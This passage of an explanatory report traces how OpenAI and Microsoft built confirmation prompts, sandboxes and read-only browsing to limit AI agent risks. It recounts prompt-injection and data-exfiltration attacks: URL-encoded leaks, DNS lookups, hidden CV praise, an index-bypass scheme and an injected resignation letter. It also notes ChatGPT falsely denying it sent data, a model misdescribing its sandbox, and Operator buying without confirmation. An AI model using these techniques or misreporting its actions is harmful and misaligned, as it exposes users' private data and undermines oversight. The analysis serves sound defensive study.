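| None, for any other request | Treats the operation as true |

OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. Its sample API specification is for a to-do list, and it marks the operation that changes the list as consequential but not the one that reads it. ChatGPT therefore asks the user every time before it changes the list. It also asks before reading the list, but the user can press "always allow" to stop being asked.

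This was a much better answer than the March 2023 rule. ChatGPT's software shows the buttons, so an attacker cannot remove them by persuading the model that confirmation is unnecessary. The cautious setting is also the default for everything except GET requests, so it applies even when a developer has never heard of it. lornajane showed developers how to go further and mark every POST operation in an existing specification as consequential without editing the original file.

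The weakness was that developers could also mark a consequential action as harmless, and some wanted fewer confirmation prompts. In the forum thread *How to stop custom GPT displaying Confirm+Deny buttons?*, a developer complained that the buttons appeared with every message that used an action, and later shared the setting as the solution. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, another developer reported that changing the setting to false for a POST request worked, and a third called this a "game changer".

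These developers' actions may have been harmless, but ChatGPT seems to have accepted the label because the developers supplied it. An action that sent email could have had the same label, and a user who pressed "always allow" once would then have had no chance to stop later messages.

### Creating and reading a reminder in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The same objection applied to Microsoft. Embrace The Red mentions Microsoft's May 2023 announcement that it would support the same plugins. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can use plugins inside "declarative agents", which are customised versions of Copilot. Microsoft adopted OpenAI's setting for these plugins and kept the setting's name.

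Microsoft explained its original defaults with an imaginary plugin for reminders. Before Copilot sent data to the plugin, it showed the data to the user, who could allow or decline the request. The user had to approve every POST request, such as one to create a reminder. GET requests, such as one to fetch existing reminders, also needed approval, but the user could choose "always allow".

The developer could reverse either default. Changing the setting to false for creating reminders added the "always allow" option, and changing it to true for fetching reminders removed the option. Microsoft advised developers to use true for any action with side effects in another system.

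Microsoft later relaxed the default for reading data. In the newer version, Copilot asks for permission the first time it uses a plugin. Once the user agrees, it can fetch reminders without asking again. It still asks before creating a reminder and shows the user what it is about to send.

Microsoft also extended the system to MCP servers. If the developer of an MCP server labels a tool as read-only, Copilot stops asking about that tool after the user's initial permission. This makes a wrong label more serious than in the original system, where the user still had to choose "always allow" before Copilot stopped asking about a tool that the developer had wrongly set to false, such as "create a reminder".

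### Reading can be the harmful action

OpenAI and Microsoft both made it easier for a model to read something than to change it. This prevents many accidents, but Embrace The Red points out that cross-plugin request forgery also works on read-only operations.

In the older attack on browsers, a web page can make a visitor's browser send a request to another site but usually cannot read the reply, so the attacker gains little from a request that only fetches something. A language model does read the reply, and the attacker's instructions can include where to send what it has read. In the Zapier demonstration, the model disclosed a private email to a stranger by fetching the email and then opening a web page, although both actions sound like reading.

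A user who had pressed "always allow" for reading email would not have been asked for approval at step 4. The remaining chance to protect the email was at step 5, when the data left.

OpenAI later added a safeguard for when an agent opens a link. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain information as well as point to a site, and that websites commonly record the addresses people request. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI*, if the system cannot independently verify that a link already existed, the agent pauses and lets the user decide. An address containing a summary of someone's latest email would be new, so this check would probably have interrupted Rehberger's attack. It also avoids asking the user each time the model reads something harmless.

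### People who approve everything

A confirmation also fails if the user agrees without thinking about it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Codex, which normally works inside a restricted environment and asks before it does anything outside.

People sometimes approved commands they did not fully understand, because they lacked the expertise, had grown tired of reviewing, or both. Others avoided approval requests by switching to an unrestricted mode. Within OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command that began with "python", even though a Python program can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how often tired users approved something harmful. But if staff at an AI company approve commands this loosely, members of the public probably do too.

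For Codex, OpenAI responded by having a second AI agent review most approval requests in place of the user, which cut stops for human approval by a factor of about 200. The second agent can also make mistakes, and testers misled it into approving commands it should have refused.

### Agents that decide when to ask

Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, needed a different kind of confirmation because it used websites through a browser, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Most websites have no API specification in which a developer has marked the "buy" button as consequential, so OpenAI trained the model to recognise when it should ask the user.

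*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes a copy of Operator's instructions that Rehberger obtained. The instructions required the model to ask the user before the final step of any task with external side effects. Such tasks included buying something, deleting or editing data, making an appointment, sending a message and moving a file. The model did not have to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, because this was only an intermediate step.

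OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) shows why such questions matter even without an attacker. OpenAI tested the model without its safeguards on 100 typical tasks, and it made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes, but the other five were partly irreversible or potentially severe. For instance, the model sent an email to the wrong person and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent.

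It then tested how reliably the model asked, using 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The measure was recall, the share of cases needing a confirmation in which the model actually asked for one. Operator's average was 92 per cent. OpenAI reported the same kind of measure for later systems:

| System | Date | All tested actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
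| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Operator with the o3 model | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given separately |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The May 2025 figures are from OpenAI (2025), an addendum to its o3 system card, and the others are from its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Small differences between the rows may not mean much. When OpenAI retested both versions of Operator for the July 2025 card, they scored 90.8 and 92.1 per cent, each about a point or two lower than before. OpenAI also said the 91.0 per cent for ChatGPT agent was too low because of flaws in the test.

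In the tests, the agents asked before almost every payment and important message, but they missed roughly 6 to 9 per cent of confirmations overall, and this rate improved little in 15 months. An agent that performs many small actions a day could take some of them without asking. The missed actions were probably less serious on average, since the agents rarely missed the critical ones.

OpenAI presented these tests mainly as measuring protection against the model's own mistakes. An attacker can also try to stop the model from asking for confirmation, as Rehberger did in 2023, so OpenAI did not rely on confirmations alone. Operator also had a separate monitor that looked for prompt injections and paused the agent when it detected one, and a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, if the user stopped watching.

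Stealing data remained the harder problem for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI tested the model with attacks from earlier red-team exercises. When an attack required the agent to fetch private information and then leak it, the model resisted in only 67 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the o3 version of Operator. These figures are for the model without its monitors and other safeguards, so real attacks should have succeeded less often. But the model alone was still vulnerable to essentially the same attack that Rehberger had demonstrated with Zapier two years earlier.

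Outside tests also found failures in the complete product. In February 2025, Willison described another demonstration by Rehberger, in which Operator visited a website where the user was already logged in, found the user's private email address and leaked it through a text box on another page. Asking the user before the final step may come too late, because a website can receive text as it is typed, before anyone presses "send".

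Operator also failed in ordinary use. AARP, the American organisation for older people, recalls that Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist. Operator's instructions required it to get confirmation before buying anything.

OpenAI later gave outside developers some control over when its models ask the user for confirmation. Developers who use GPT-5.5 in their own applications can write a confirmation policy, and OpenAI trained the model to follow it alongside OpenAI's policy for high-risk actions. This lets developers reduce pointless interruptions, but the user's protection again depends partly on the developer's judgment.

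### Approval rules for Dots

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, make consent more pressing because they work without waiting for a request. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, they can use more than 4,000 apps. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot noticed that someone had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice and asked for approval before sending it.

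Dots come with rules for when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own for particular actions. When a Dot does background research on its own initiative, OpenAI restricts its app tools to reading. The Dot cannot send messages, change anything in an app, or control a browser or computer. The software enforces these limits, so they don't depend only on the model following an instruction. They also make it harder for the model to leak what it reads, since the data in Rehberger's demonstrations left through a web page.

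When a Dot is working on a task, it has more freedom and the approval rules matter more. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026. Plus users in the United States also got Wallet, a feature that completes purchases in ChatGPT with the user's approval, and Dots can now sign in to websites with saved passwords. Access to more accounts makes a Dot more useful, but it also increases what an attacker who takes control of the Dot can do.

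TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reports that the system should also pause or stop a Dot if it detects malicious instructions. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this model was significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, but it did not give rates for either.

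In its *Security & Privacy* guidance, OpenAI tells developers of the plugins that Dots use to rely on ChatGPT's own confirmation prompts for destructive actions and to assume that prompt injections will reach their servers. In 2023, OpenAI expected each developer to build their own confirmation prompt.

OpenAI and Microsoft largely answered the objection for purchases, messages and other changes once their own software or models began asking the user for approval, although this safeguard can still fail if labels are wrong or users approve carelessly. They have only partly answered it for private data, which a model may read and leak without the user being asked.

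## Running the model's code in a sandbox with no internet access

OpenAI staff approved every Python command, which showed that confirmation prompts are a weak safeguard for programs. Critics objected that model-written code could have unintended effects. A program meant to tidy a folder might delete the wrong files, and one meant to collect prices from a shop's website might send so many requests that the site stops responding. An indirect prompt injection could also lead the model to write harmful code for an attacker.

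In its launch announcement, OpenAI said its main concern in letting models run code was preventing unintended effects in the real world. It therefore made Code Interpreter run every program in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access.

### What each part of the sandbox was for

A Code Interpreter user could upload a spreadsheet, ask for a chart and download the result. The model wrote a Python program, the sandbox ran it, and the output went back into the conversation. The sandbox had five main protections:

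| Part of the design | Harm it prevents or limits |
|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Code damages the user's computer or OpenAI's other systems |
| No internet access | Code attacks a website, deletes data from a remote database or sends the user's files to a stranger |
| Temporary disk | Uploaded files and unwanted changes stay on the system indefinitely |
| Session time limit | A session keeps running long after anyone needs it |
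| Resource limits | One session takes computing power that other users need |

In 2023 OpenAI explained only the isolation and the network block, so the last three rows are inferences from how those parts work. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), which covers Codex, goes into more detail. With network access, a coding mistake could flood a website with requests or destroy data in a remote database. On a user's own computer, it could delete files or change important settings.

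Containers provide the isolation, according to Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*. A container is a walled-off part of a computer where programs can run without touching the rest of the machine. ChatGPT's browser ran in a separate isolated service.

Without internet access, a program in the sandbox couldn't look up the current exchange rate or download missing software. OpenAI partly made up for this by installing software in advance. The newsletter Latent Space counted more than 330 libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, and users could upload others. OpenAI acknowledged that keeping the sandbox offline limited its usefulness but called this "the right initial tradeoff". The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI already expected to relax the rule.

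### Attempts to reach outside the sandbox

In May 2023 a member of the forum LessWrong spent about 20 hours testing Code Interpreter and described the results in *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*. The model falsely told the tester that it could use files only in two folders, could not run system commands and kept nothing between conversations. The tester could read almost any file on the system and wrote more than 80 gigabytes to the disk within minutes. Each program could run for only 120 seconds, but the model could get round this limit by running several programs in a row.

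However, the tester could not connect to the internet from the sandbox. OpenAI had removed a standard command for contacting other machines, and when the tester found another way to run it, the command still failed to connect.

Someone who said they had helped build the feature replied that OpenAI did not intend the model or the Python program to provide any security boundary. It wanted users to be able to look around and run code, and the files they could see contained nothing sensitive. Some of the model's supposed rules were meant to stop it from damaging its own environment, and others were unwanted behaviour that OpenAI was trying to remove. The block on internet access, though, was meant to protect other people.

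This was a sensible design. Anyone who can run Python can get round most restrictions inside the sandbox, so OpenAI needed a barrier around it. The 80 gigabytes suggest that the resource limits were loose. The same person said OpenAI had been generous on purpose during development and had other controls that users could not see.

The model's unreliable claims about its own environment also caused a false alarm. In *Did GPT-4 Code Interpreter Escape From Its Sandbox?*, Ivers thought he had seen it escape. After discussing the evidence with Willison, he concluded that GPT-4 had invented a connection between his uploaded files and documents in its training data based on the files' names.

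Security researcher Marco Figueroa explored the sandbox again in 2024. 0DIN's *Prompt Injecting Your Way to Shell* describes how he used simple prompts to upload programs, run them and move files. All of this stayed inside the sandbox, according to Wancore's *ChatGPT allows access to underlying sandbox OS, playbook data*, but Figueroa said he could not, for legal reasons, upload malicious programs to try to break out.

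These tests only weakly support OpenAI's claim that the sandbox was isolated. The LessWrong tester admitted knowing little about cybersecurity, and Figueroa did not attempt the kind of attack that would have properly tested the isolation.

### One user's files and another person's GPT

The LessWrong tester saved a file in one conversation and opened it in another, although the model had said this was impossible. The tester never noticed two users sharing a sandbox. The person who had worked on the feature explained that OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox, so one user's conversations could share files. This person agreed that the sharing was surprising but said it had no security impact.

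That view was reasonable in May 2023, when the conversations all belonged to the same person, but not after OpenAI launched GPTs in November. A user could then open a GPT with instructions written by a stranger, and that GPT used the same sandbox as the user's other conversations.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post about this lack of isolation, gives the example of someone who uploads a file about their personal finances for ChatGPT to analyse. If they then opened a stranger's GPT that used Code Interpreter, the GPT could read or overwrite the file. The problem also affected people who built GPTs, because Code Interpreter copied a private GPT's reference files into the shared space, where the user's other GPTs could read them.

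OpenAI received a report of the flaw in early November 2023 and confirmed that it was a security problem, but did not answer later questions about progress. Embrace The Red published the details after more than 90 days. By then OpenAI had made one change, switching Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs. It fixed the flaw in May 2024.

None of the tests found one user's files in another user's sandbox. But until the fix, a stranger could get someone's files without access to their sandbox by persuading them to use a GPT the stranger had made.

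### Uploaded files could leave through another tool

The network block applied only to code in the sandbox, so ChatGPT's other tools could still open web pages in the same conversation.

Rehberger showed in 2023 that an attacker could use this gap to steal uploaded files, and a Tom's Hardware journalist reproduced the attack in *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*. The journalist uploaded a file containing a made-up password and gave ChatGPT the address of a web page he had prepared. The page had a weather forecast and some instructions for the model. ChatGPT summarised the forecast but also put the file's contents into a web address and opened that address, which sent the password to the journalist's server. Rehberger had used the same method in his Zapier demonstration.

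The attack worked often, but not every time. In some conversations ChatGPT refused to open the page or to send the data. In others it produced a link that would send the data only if the user clicked it. Tom's Hardware reported no response from OpenAI.

The sandbox worked here, since the code never connected to the internet, but the contents of the user's file still leaked. To prevent this, OpenAI needed to control everything that could read the file or send out its contents, not just the program that opened it.

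### Plugins that supplied the missing connection

On 24 March, within a day of the plugin launch, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out a similar gap on Twitter. OpenAI had taken ChatGPT's code offline for safety but let ChatGPT use Zapier, which offered more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. Keeping the code offline limited ChatGPT's reach only if no other plugin connected it to the internet. For example, code in the sandbox could produce a list of names and messages but could not email anyone, while the model could read the list and use Zapier to send the emails.

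OpenAI saw third-party plugins as the safer way to connect its models to the outside world. There was some logic to this, since a plugin offers a fixed list of operations, while a program with internet access can send almost any request to almost any address. The argument is weaker for a plugin like Zapier, which has thousands of possible actions. It also depended on the plugin review and confirmation steps, which OpenAI enforced unevenly.

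Some plugins offered to run code online. *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023) described a plugin that was like OpenAI's Code Interpreter "but on steroids". It gave ChatGPT a complete cloud environment where it could run any command and use the internet. The plugin's sandbox protected the user's computer, but a mistake could still affect other systems online.

OpenAI was inconsistent about these plugins, as its reversal over Code Runner showed. In the thread *OpenAI Rejecting Code Execution Plugins for no reason*, another developer mentioned Noteable, which ran code written by the model and had briefly disappeared from the store. OpenAI's rejection of Code Runner didn't explain what a code-running plugin would need to do to be acceptable, so developers guessed that OpenAI might want a person to look at code before running it, or might not want competition for Code Interpreter.

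### Giving Codex internet access

OpenAI kept the same basic rule when it launched Codex on 16 May 2025. Each task ran in its own container. The container could go online to download the user's project and the software the project needed, but OpenAI cut the connection before the model started working.

The addendum explains that OpenAI relied on the network block to stop users from directing Codex to attack websites, to keep the model's mistakes from affecting outside systems and to protect the model from injected instructions on web pages. The block also limited the damage if an injection got through another way, such as in the project's own files. In OpenAI's tests the model ignored 98 per cent of injections, so the block was a second defence against the rest.

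Eighteen days later, OpenAI let users turn on internet access, announcing the change in an update to *Introducing Codex* (2025). *Agent internet access*, OpenAI's guide to the feature, describes the controls that replaced the ban. Access is off by default. Users who turn it on can choose which domains Codex may contact and can block all requests except those meant for fetching information.

The guide illustrates the danger with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub. The report includes a command that supposedly reproduces the error but actually sends information about the user's latest code change to an outside server. Willison thought OpenAI's response, with internet access off by default and a list of permitted domains, looked sensible. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* also welcomed the default, but warned that an attacker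 could use an injection to take over Codex once its user had enabled internet access.

A list of permitted domains is safe only if every domain on it is safe. OpenAI offers a ready-made list for common programming needs, which includes github.com and azure.com, where members of the public can host their own material. OpenAI's *Shell*, a guide for developers using a different product, advises against permitting any domain that an attacker could use to receive stolen data. The ready-made list doesn't seem to meet that standard. Blocking requests that send data helps, but as the password test showed, an attacker can also put information into the address of a page.

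When Codex runs on a user's own computer, OpenAI also keeps network access off in the default sandbox unless the user enables it.

### Packages and downloads in ChatGPT

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's own code environment more cautiously. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, discovered the changes that January but found no documentation of them. ChatGPT could now run code in many more languages, install software packages through an intermediary OpenAI server, and download files from the web with a separate tool. Code in the container still could not contact other sites directly.

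Willison tested whether an attacker could use the download tool to steal data by putting the data into a web address. The tool would not open an address unless it had already appeared in the conversation through ChatGPT's web tool. He then tried the web tool, which accepted a short address he had constructed but blocked a longer one containing earlier prompts. Willison thought the system was probably safe, but wanted a more experienced security researcher to attack it.

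In March 2026, OpenAI described a more open system for developers who build their own applications with its models. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, explained that agents often need to fetch live data, call outside services or install packages, but that unrestricted access could expose private information or affect systems by accident. Their solution works like this:

1. The container has no outbound network access by default. An administrator has to approve a list of domains for the organisation, and the developer then has to enable access for the task.
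2. When code in the container sends a request, it goes through an intermediary server, which checks the destination against the list.
3. If the destination needs a password or access key, the intermediary adds it. The model and the code see only a placeholder, so an injection cannot make them reveal the real one.

The third step is an improvement on simply letting code access the internet, but it protects only the credentials. A user's documents are still in the container, and the model must be able to read them to do its work.

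### The leak through address lookups

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that data could leave ChatGPT's supposedly offline container. OpenAI had blocked direct connections but still allowed lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find a website's address from its name. An attacker could pass information to an outside server by hiding small pieces of data in the names being looked up.

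The attack could begin with a prompt the user copied from a website, perhaps because it promised to unlock premium features, or with a malicious GPT. Check Point's researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor and uploaded laboratory results containing a patient's name to it. Their server received the name and the GPT's medical assessment. When they asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere, it replied that it had not.

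ChatGPT showed no confirmation prompt, because neither the model nor the software around it detected that the lookups were sending data. The researchers could also send commands into the container and receive the results without going through the model's safety checks. They reported no victims and described no escape from the container into OpenAI's other systems.

Check Point Research reported the flaw to OpenAI, which had already identified the underlying problem and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026, more than a month before the researchers published the findings. It is unclear how long the route had been open. The earlier tests don't settle this, because a direct connection to another machine can fail even if lookups can carry data.

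OpenAI has since made it easier to return to something like the original trade-off. In February 2026, it announced an optional setting called Lockdown Mode in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The setting was at first for organisations, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to saved copies of pages and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for data analysis, although users can still upload their own. OpenAI warns that instructions hidden in an uploaded file could still distort an answer.

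Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* points out. For Codex, OpenAI relies on the settings described above and an "Elevated Risk" label. It says it will remove such labels once safeguards are good enough for general use.

In 2023, OpenAI largely answered the objection for code running in its own sandbox, but not for plugins that ran code online or for files that could be sent out through ChatGPT's other tools. It has since replaced much of its ban on internet access with optional access and filters, which are more useful but can fail in more ways.

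## Limiting the ChatGPT browser to reading pages

OpenAI could keep its code sandbox offline, but a web browser has to connect to the web. Critics objected that giving ChatGPT a browser could let it do harm on the live web, and could let it take publishers' content by reading articles for people without sending the publishers visitors.

OpenAI's own researchers had described the first danger in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), for which they trained a model to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. They pointed out that a model that could fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia and then quote its own edit as a source. WebGPT could not fill in forms. It had ten commands, including searching, following a numbered link, scrolling and quoting. The researchers also thought that the burden of proof for safety should rise as models became more capable.

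The second objection came from people who ran websites. In *Should you block ChatGPT’s web browser plugin from accessing your website?*, Search Engine Land noted that outside tools could already feed a site's text to OpenAI's models for summarising, but expected an official browser to make this far more common.

### What each limit was for

OpenAI named WebGPT as one of the inspirations for ChatGPT's browser. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described these limits:

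| Limit | What it did | Objection it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only browser | Gave the model a page's text, with no screen to click on | Harm on the live web |
| GET requests only | Let the model ask for pages but not send changes | Harm on the live web |
| No form submission | Ruled out purchases, posts and other transactions | Harm on the live web |
| Bing's safe mode | Kept some problematic pages from reaching the model and the user | Harm, mainly to users |
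| Isolated service | Separated browsing from OpenAI's other systems | Harm, mainly to OpenAI |
| Rate limits | Stopped ChatGPT from sending a site too much traffic | Harm to websites |
| Obedience to robots.txt | Kept the browser away from pages whose owners had refused it | Taking content |
| Visible citations | Showed which sites ChatGPT had used | Taking content |

The file robots.txt contains a site's instructions to automated visitors. OpenAI's browser identified itself as "ChatGPT-User", so a publisher could refuse it by name. Six days after the launch, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Bot* (2023) pointed site owners to OpenAI's instructions for doing so. But a site's server will still send the page to a visitor that ignores robots.txt, so publishers depended on OpenAI to keep its promise to obey the file.

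Citations gave publishers credit and helped users check answers, but a reader who already had the answer might not click the link. OpenAI seemed aware of this problem, since it asked for more ideas about driving traffic back to its sources.

### Why reading pages was still risky

OpenAI said the GET-only rule "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain kinds of risk. There are two main reasons why some risk remained.

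A request for a page can send information out, as in the Zapier and Code Interpreter demonstrations. For example, if Jane Smith had told ChatGPT that she was pregnant, hidden text on a page about parental leave could get the model to open leave.example/?note=jane-smith-is-pregnant. The browser would send this as an ordinary GET request, without submitting a form.

The other reason is that a page can instruct the model even if nothing leaves the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* (2023) describes a test of this. A journalist used a tool by the security researcher Kai Greshake to add nearly invisible praise from a supposed "expert recruiter" to a CV, then had ChatGPT read the CV through a PDF plugin and asked whether to hire the candidate. ChatGPT repeated the praise and said the person seemed like a strong hire. It had only read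 a document, but its answer could have led an employer to make a bad decision.

These attacks often failed. The journalist also pasted text telling ChatGPT to add an invisible image that would send out the user's messages. ChatGPT refused, both with plugins and with OpenAI's browser, and said adding the image would be unsafe. Tom's Hardware estimated that the model might follow injected instructions half the time or less, but pointed out that even a 10 per cent success rate would be useful to a thief with many targets.

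The ban on forms was more dependable because it applied regardless of what the model tried to do. Text on a web page could lead the model to attempt a purchase, but the browser couldn't complete it. The browser also ran on OpenAI's servers, not in the user's own browser, where the user might be logged in to a bank or email account. Neither Rehberger nor Tom's Hardware reported getting OpenAI's 2023 browser to submit a form, although neither seems to have tried systematically.

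### The suspension of Browse with Bing

OpenAI switched off its browser, by then called Browse with Bing, on 3 July 2023, about seven weeks after opening it to Plus subscribers. OpenAI said in its release notes that the browser could "occasionally display content in ways we don't want". For example, if a user asked for the full text of a page, ChatGPT might provide it.

The notice did not mention paywalls, but users had found that they could read subscriber-only articles by asking ChatGPT to print them. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* (2023) reports that Microsoft's head of Bing had discussed the problem on Twitter about a week earlier. He said Bing Chat had a mechanism to keep paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had marked it, and that he would tell OpenAI to double-check its product.

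OpenAI explained the shutdown in a longer notice in its help centre, saying it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" and wanted to "do right by content owners". *OpenAI Disables ChatGPT Bing Web Browser Plugin* (Nicastro, 2023) quotes the notice in full.

Browsing returned on 27 September, more than 12 weeks later. According to the announcement in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols* (2023), the updates included following robots.txt and identifying the browser to websites, so that sites could control how ChatGPT used them. Browsing left beta on 17 October.

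OpenAI had already promised both things in March, so it was odd to list them as updates. The earlier browser seems to have obeyed robots.txt at least some of the time. In the forum thread *Model: Web Browsing almost always says "click failed"*, one user complained that it could hardly open anything, and another blamed sites that disallowed bots. OpenAI had said that obeying robots.txt would sometimes produce the "click failed" message. The September version was probably stricter. The Decoder's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT loose on the Internet again* reported that ChatGPT could no longer read sites that had blocked it, such as the New York Times, even where there was no paywall.

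The Decoder also noted that OpenAI's announcement did not mention paywalls. Publishers could now use robots.txt to block all visits by ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not say what would happen if a user asked for the full text of a page that the browser was allowed to open. The changes also did not help publishers who wanted ChatGPT to send them readers. The Decoder argued that losing traffic mattered more to most of them than a few leaked articles.

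### Why publishers got a shutdown

OpenAI responded differently to security researchers. According to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger told OpenAI in early 2023 about a way to steal data from ChatGPT conversations without the user clicking anything. He found little interest in fixing it, and the first partial fix came in December.

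OpenAI's notices do not explain the difference, so the reasons can only be inferred. Copying an article required no skill or attacker, and any subscriber could show a publisher the result. The publishers were identifiable companies that could sue, while the possible victims of a data leak were individual users who might never notice it. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI worded its September notice carefully because of legal worries, since it already faced several lawsuits.

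Another likely reason is that OpenAI could fix the publishers' problem by making the browser obey robots.txt more strictly, and then switch it back on. Nobody had a reliable defence against indirect prompt injection, so if OpenAI had promised to keep browsing off until that was fixed, it could have stayed off for years. This is a practical reason for not shutting down the browser, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI took so long to start closing a particular leak that Rehberger described.

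### Plugins with their own browsing rules

OpenAI's suspension notice covered only Browse with Bing. Third-party plugins such as WebPilot also read web pages, and they did not share its limits.

OpenAI's browser fetched pages itself, but with the WebPilot plugin, ChatGPT sent the page's address to the plugin's server, which fetched the page with its own software. A participant in the forum thread *CHATGPT scraping news site, UA and third parties* explained that each plugin was responsible for respecting robots.txt. OpenAI could have made this a condition of approval, but the participant thought it would be hard to enforce. *How ChatGPT plugins work*, by DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots, adds that a plugin's server could make any kind of web request. A publisher that had blocked "ChatGPT-User" might therefore still have its articles summarised in ChatGPT through a plugin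 it did not recognise.

Users had a reason to prefer the less restricted tool. The person who complained about OpenAI's failed clicks had found that WebPilot returned results.

The plugins were also less secure. In May 2023, browsing and plugins were separate versions of ChatGPT that users chose from a menu, so a page opened in OpenAI's browser probably could not trigger a plugin. But WebPilot worked alongside other plugins, and Tom's Hardware used it to repeat Rehberger's flight-search demonstration with a doctored copy of one of its own articles.

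### Browsers that click and type

OpenAI abandoned the read-only rule in 2025, when Operator and then ChatGPT agent began filling in forms on websites. In October, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent mode can click and type in the user's own browser, including on sites where the user is logged in.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that researchers showed soon after the launch that they could steer Atlas with hidden text. OpenAI also looked for such attacks by training a language model to attack the agent, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes. The attacking model proposed a hidden instruction, and a simulator showed how the agent would reason and act after reading it. The attacking model then revised the instruction and tried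 again. Some of its attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

In one attack, a model placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. The 2023 ChatGPT browser might also have followed hidden instructions, but it could not have sent the letter because it could only read pages.

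OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. The company did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer Atlas became. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to give it narrow tasks.

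OpenAI had never claimed to have solved the problem, and because of the remaining risk it did not let its 2023 browser use forms. But in 2025 it accepted that risk in a browser that could send email and spend money.

By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from successful attacks. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers disguised as a routine message about company restructuring. The attack worked in half of their tests with one user request. OpenAI thought filters would usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. It compared an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software limits how much money the worker can give away.

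OpenAI says an attacker needs both a way to influence the model and something dangerous for the model to do. By this standard, the 2023 limits were well chosen, because although any page could influence the model, it could take few dangerous actions through the browser.

Before an agent opens a link, OpenAI now compares the address with an index of public web pages, which it builds without using anyone's conversations. On his blog, Embrace the Red, Rehberger describes a way round this check, which OpenAI also acknowledges in its paper on the check. An attacker could prepare 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit, and wait for them to enter the index. Hidden instructions could then make the model spell out a secret by opening the matching pages in order. This would be slow, and the requests might arrive in the wrong order. Rehberger suggested making the attack harder by preventing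 an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session.

### Paywalls and robots.txt after 2025

The behaviour that led OpenAI to suspend Browse with Bing returned with Atlas. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) describes a test in which Atlas retrieved the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in the MIT Technology Review. ChatGPT's ordinary interface could not do this, because the magazine had blocked OpenAI's crawlers.

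To a website, the Atlas agent looks like a person using Chrome, so a publisher that blocks it by name may lose human readers. The magazine's paywall also hid the text only from people, because its server sent the whole article and covered it with a request to subscribe. A text-only browser could also read the covered text, which may be how some of the paywalled articles leaked in 2023.

Atlas seemed to avoid articles from media companies that were suing OpenAI. When asked to summarise a New York Times article, it used reports from four other outlets. OpenAI had suspended Browse with Bing, but it did not suspend Atlas and was still updating it that December.

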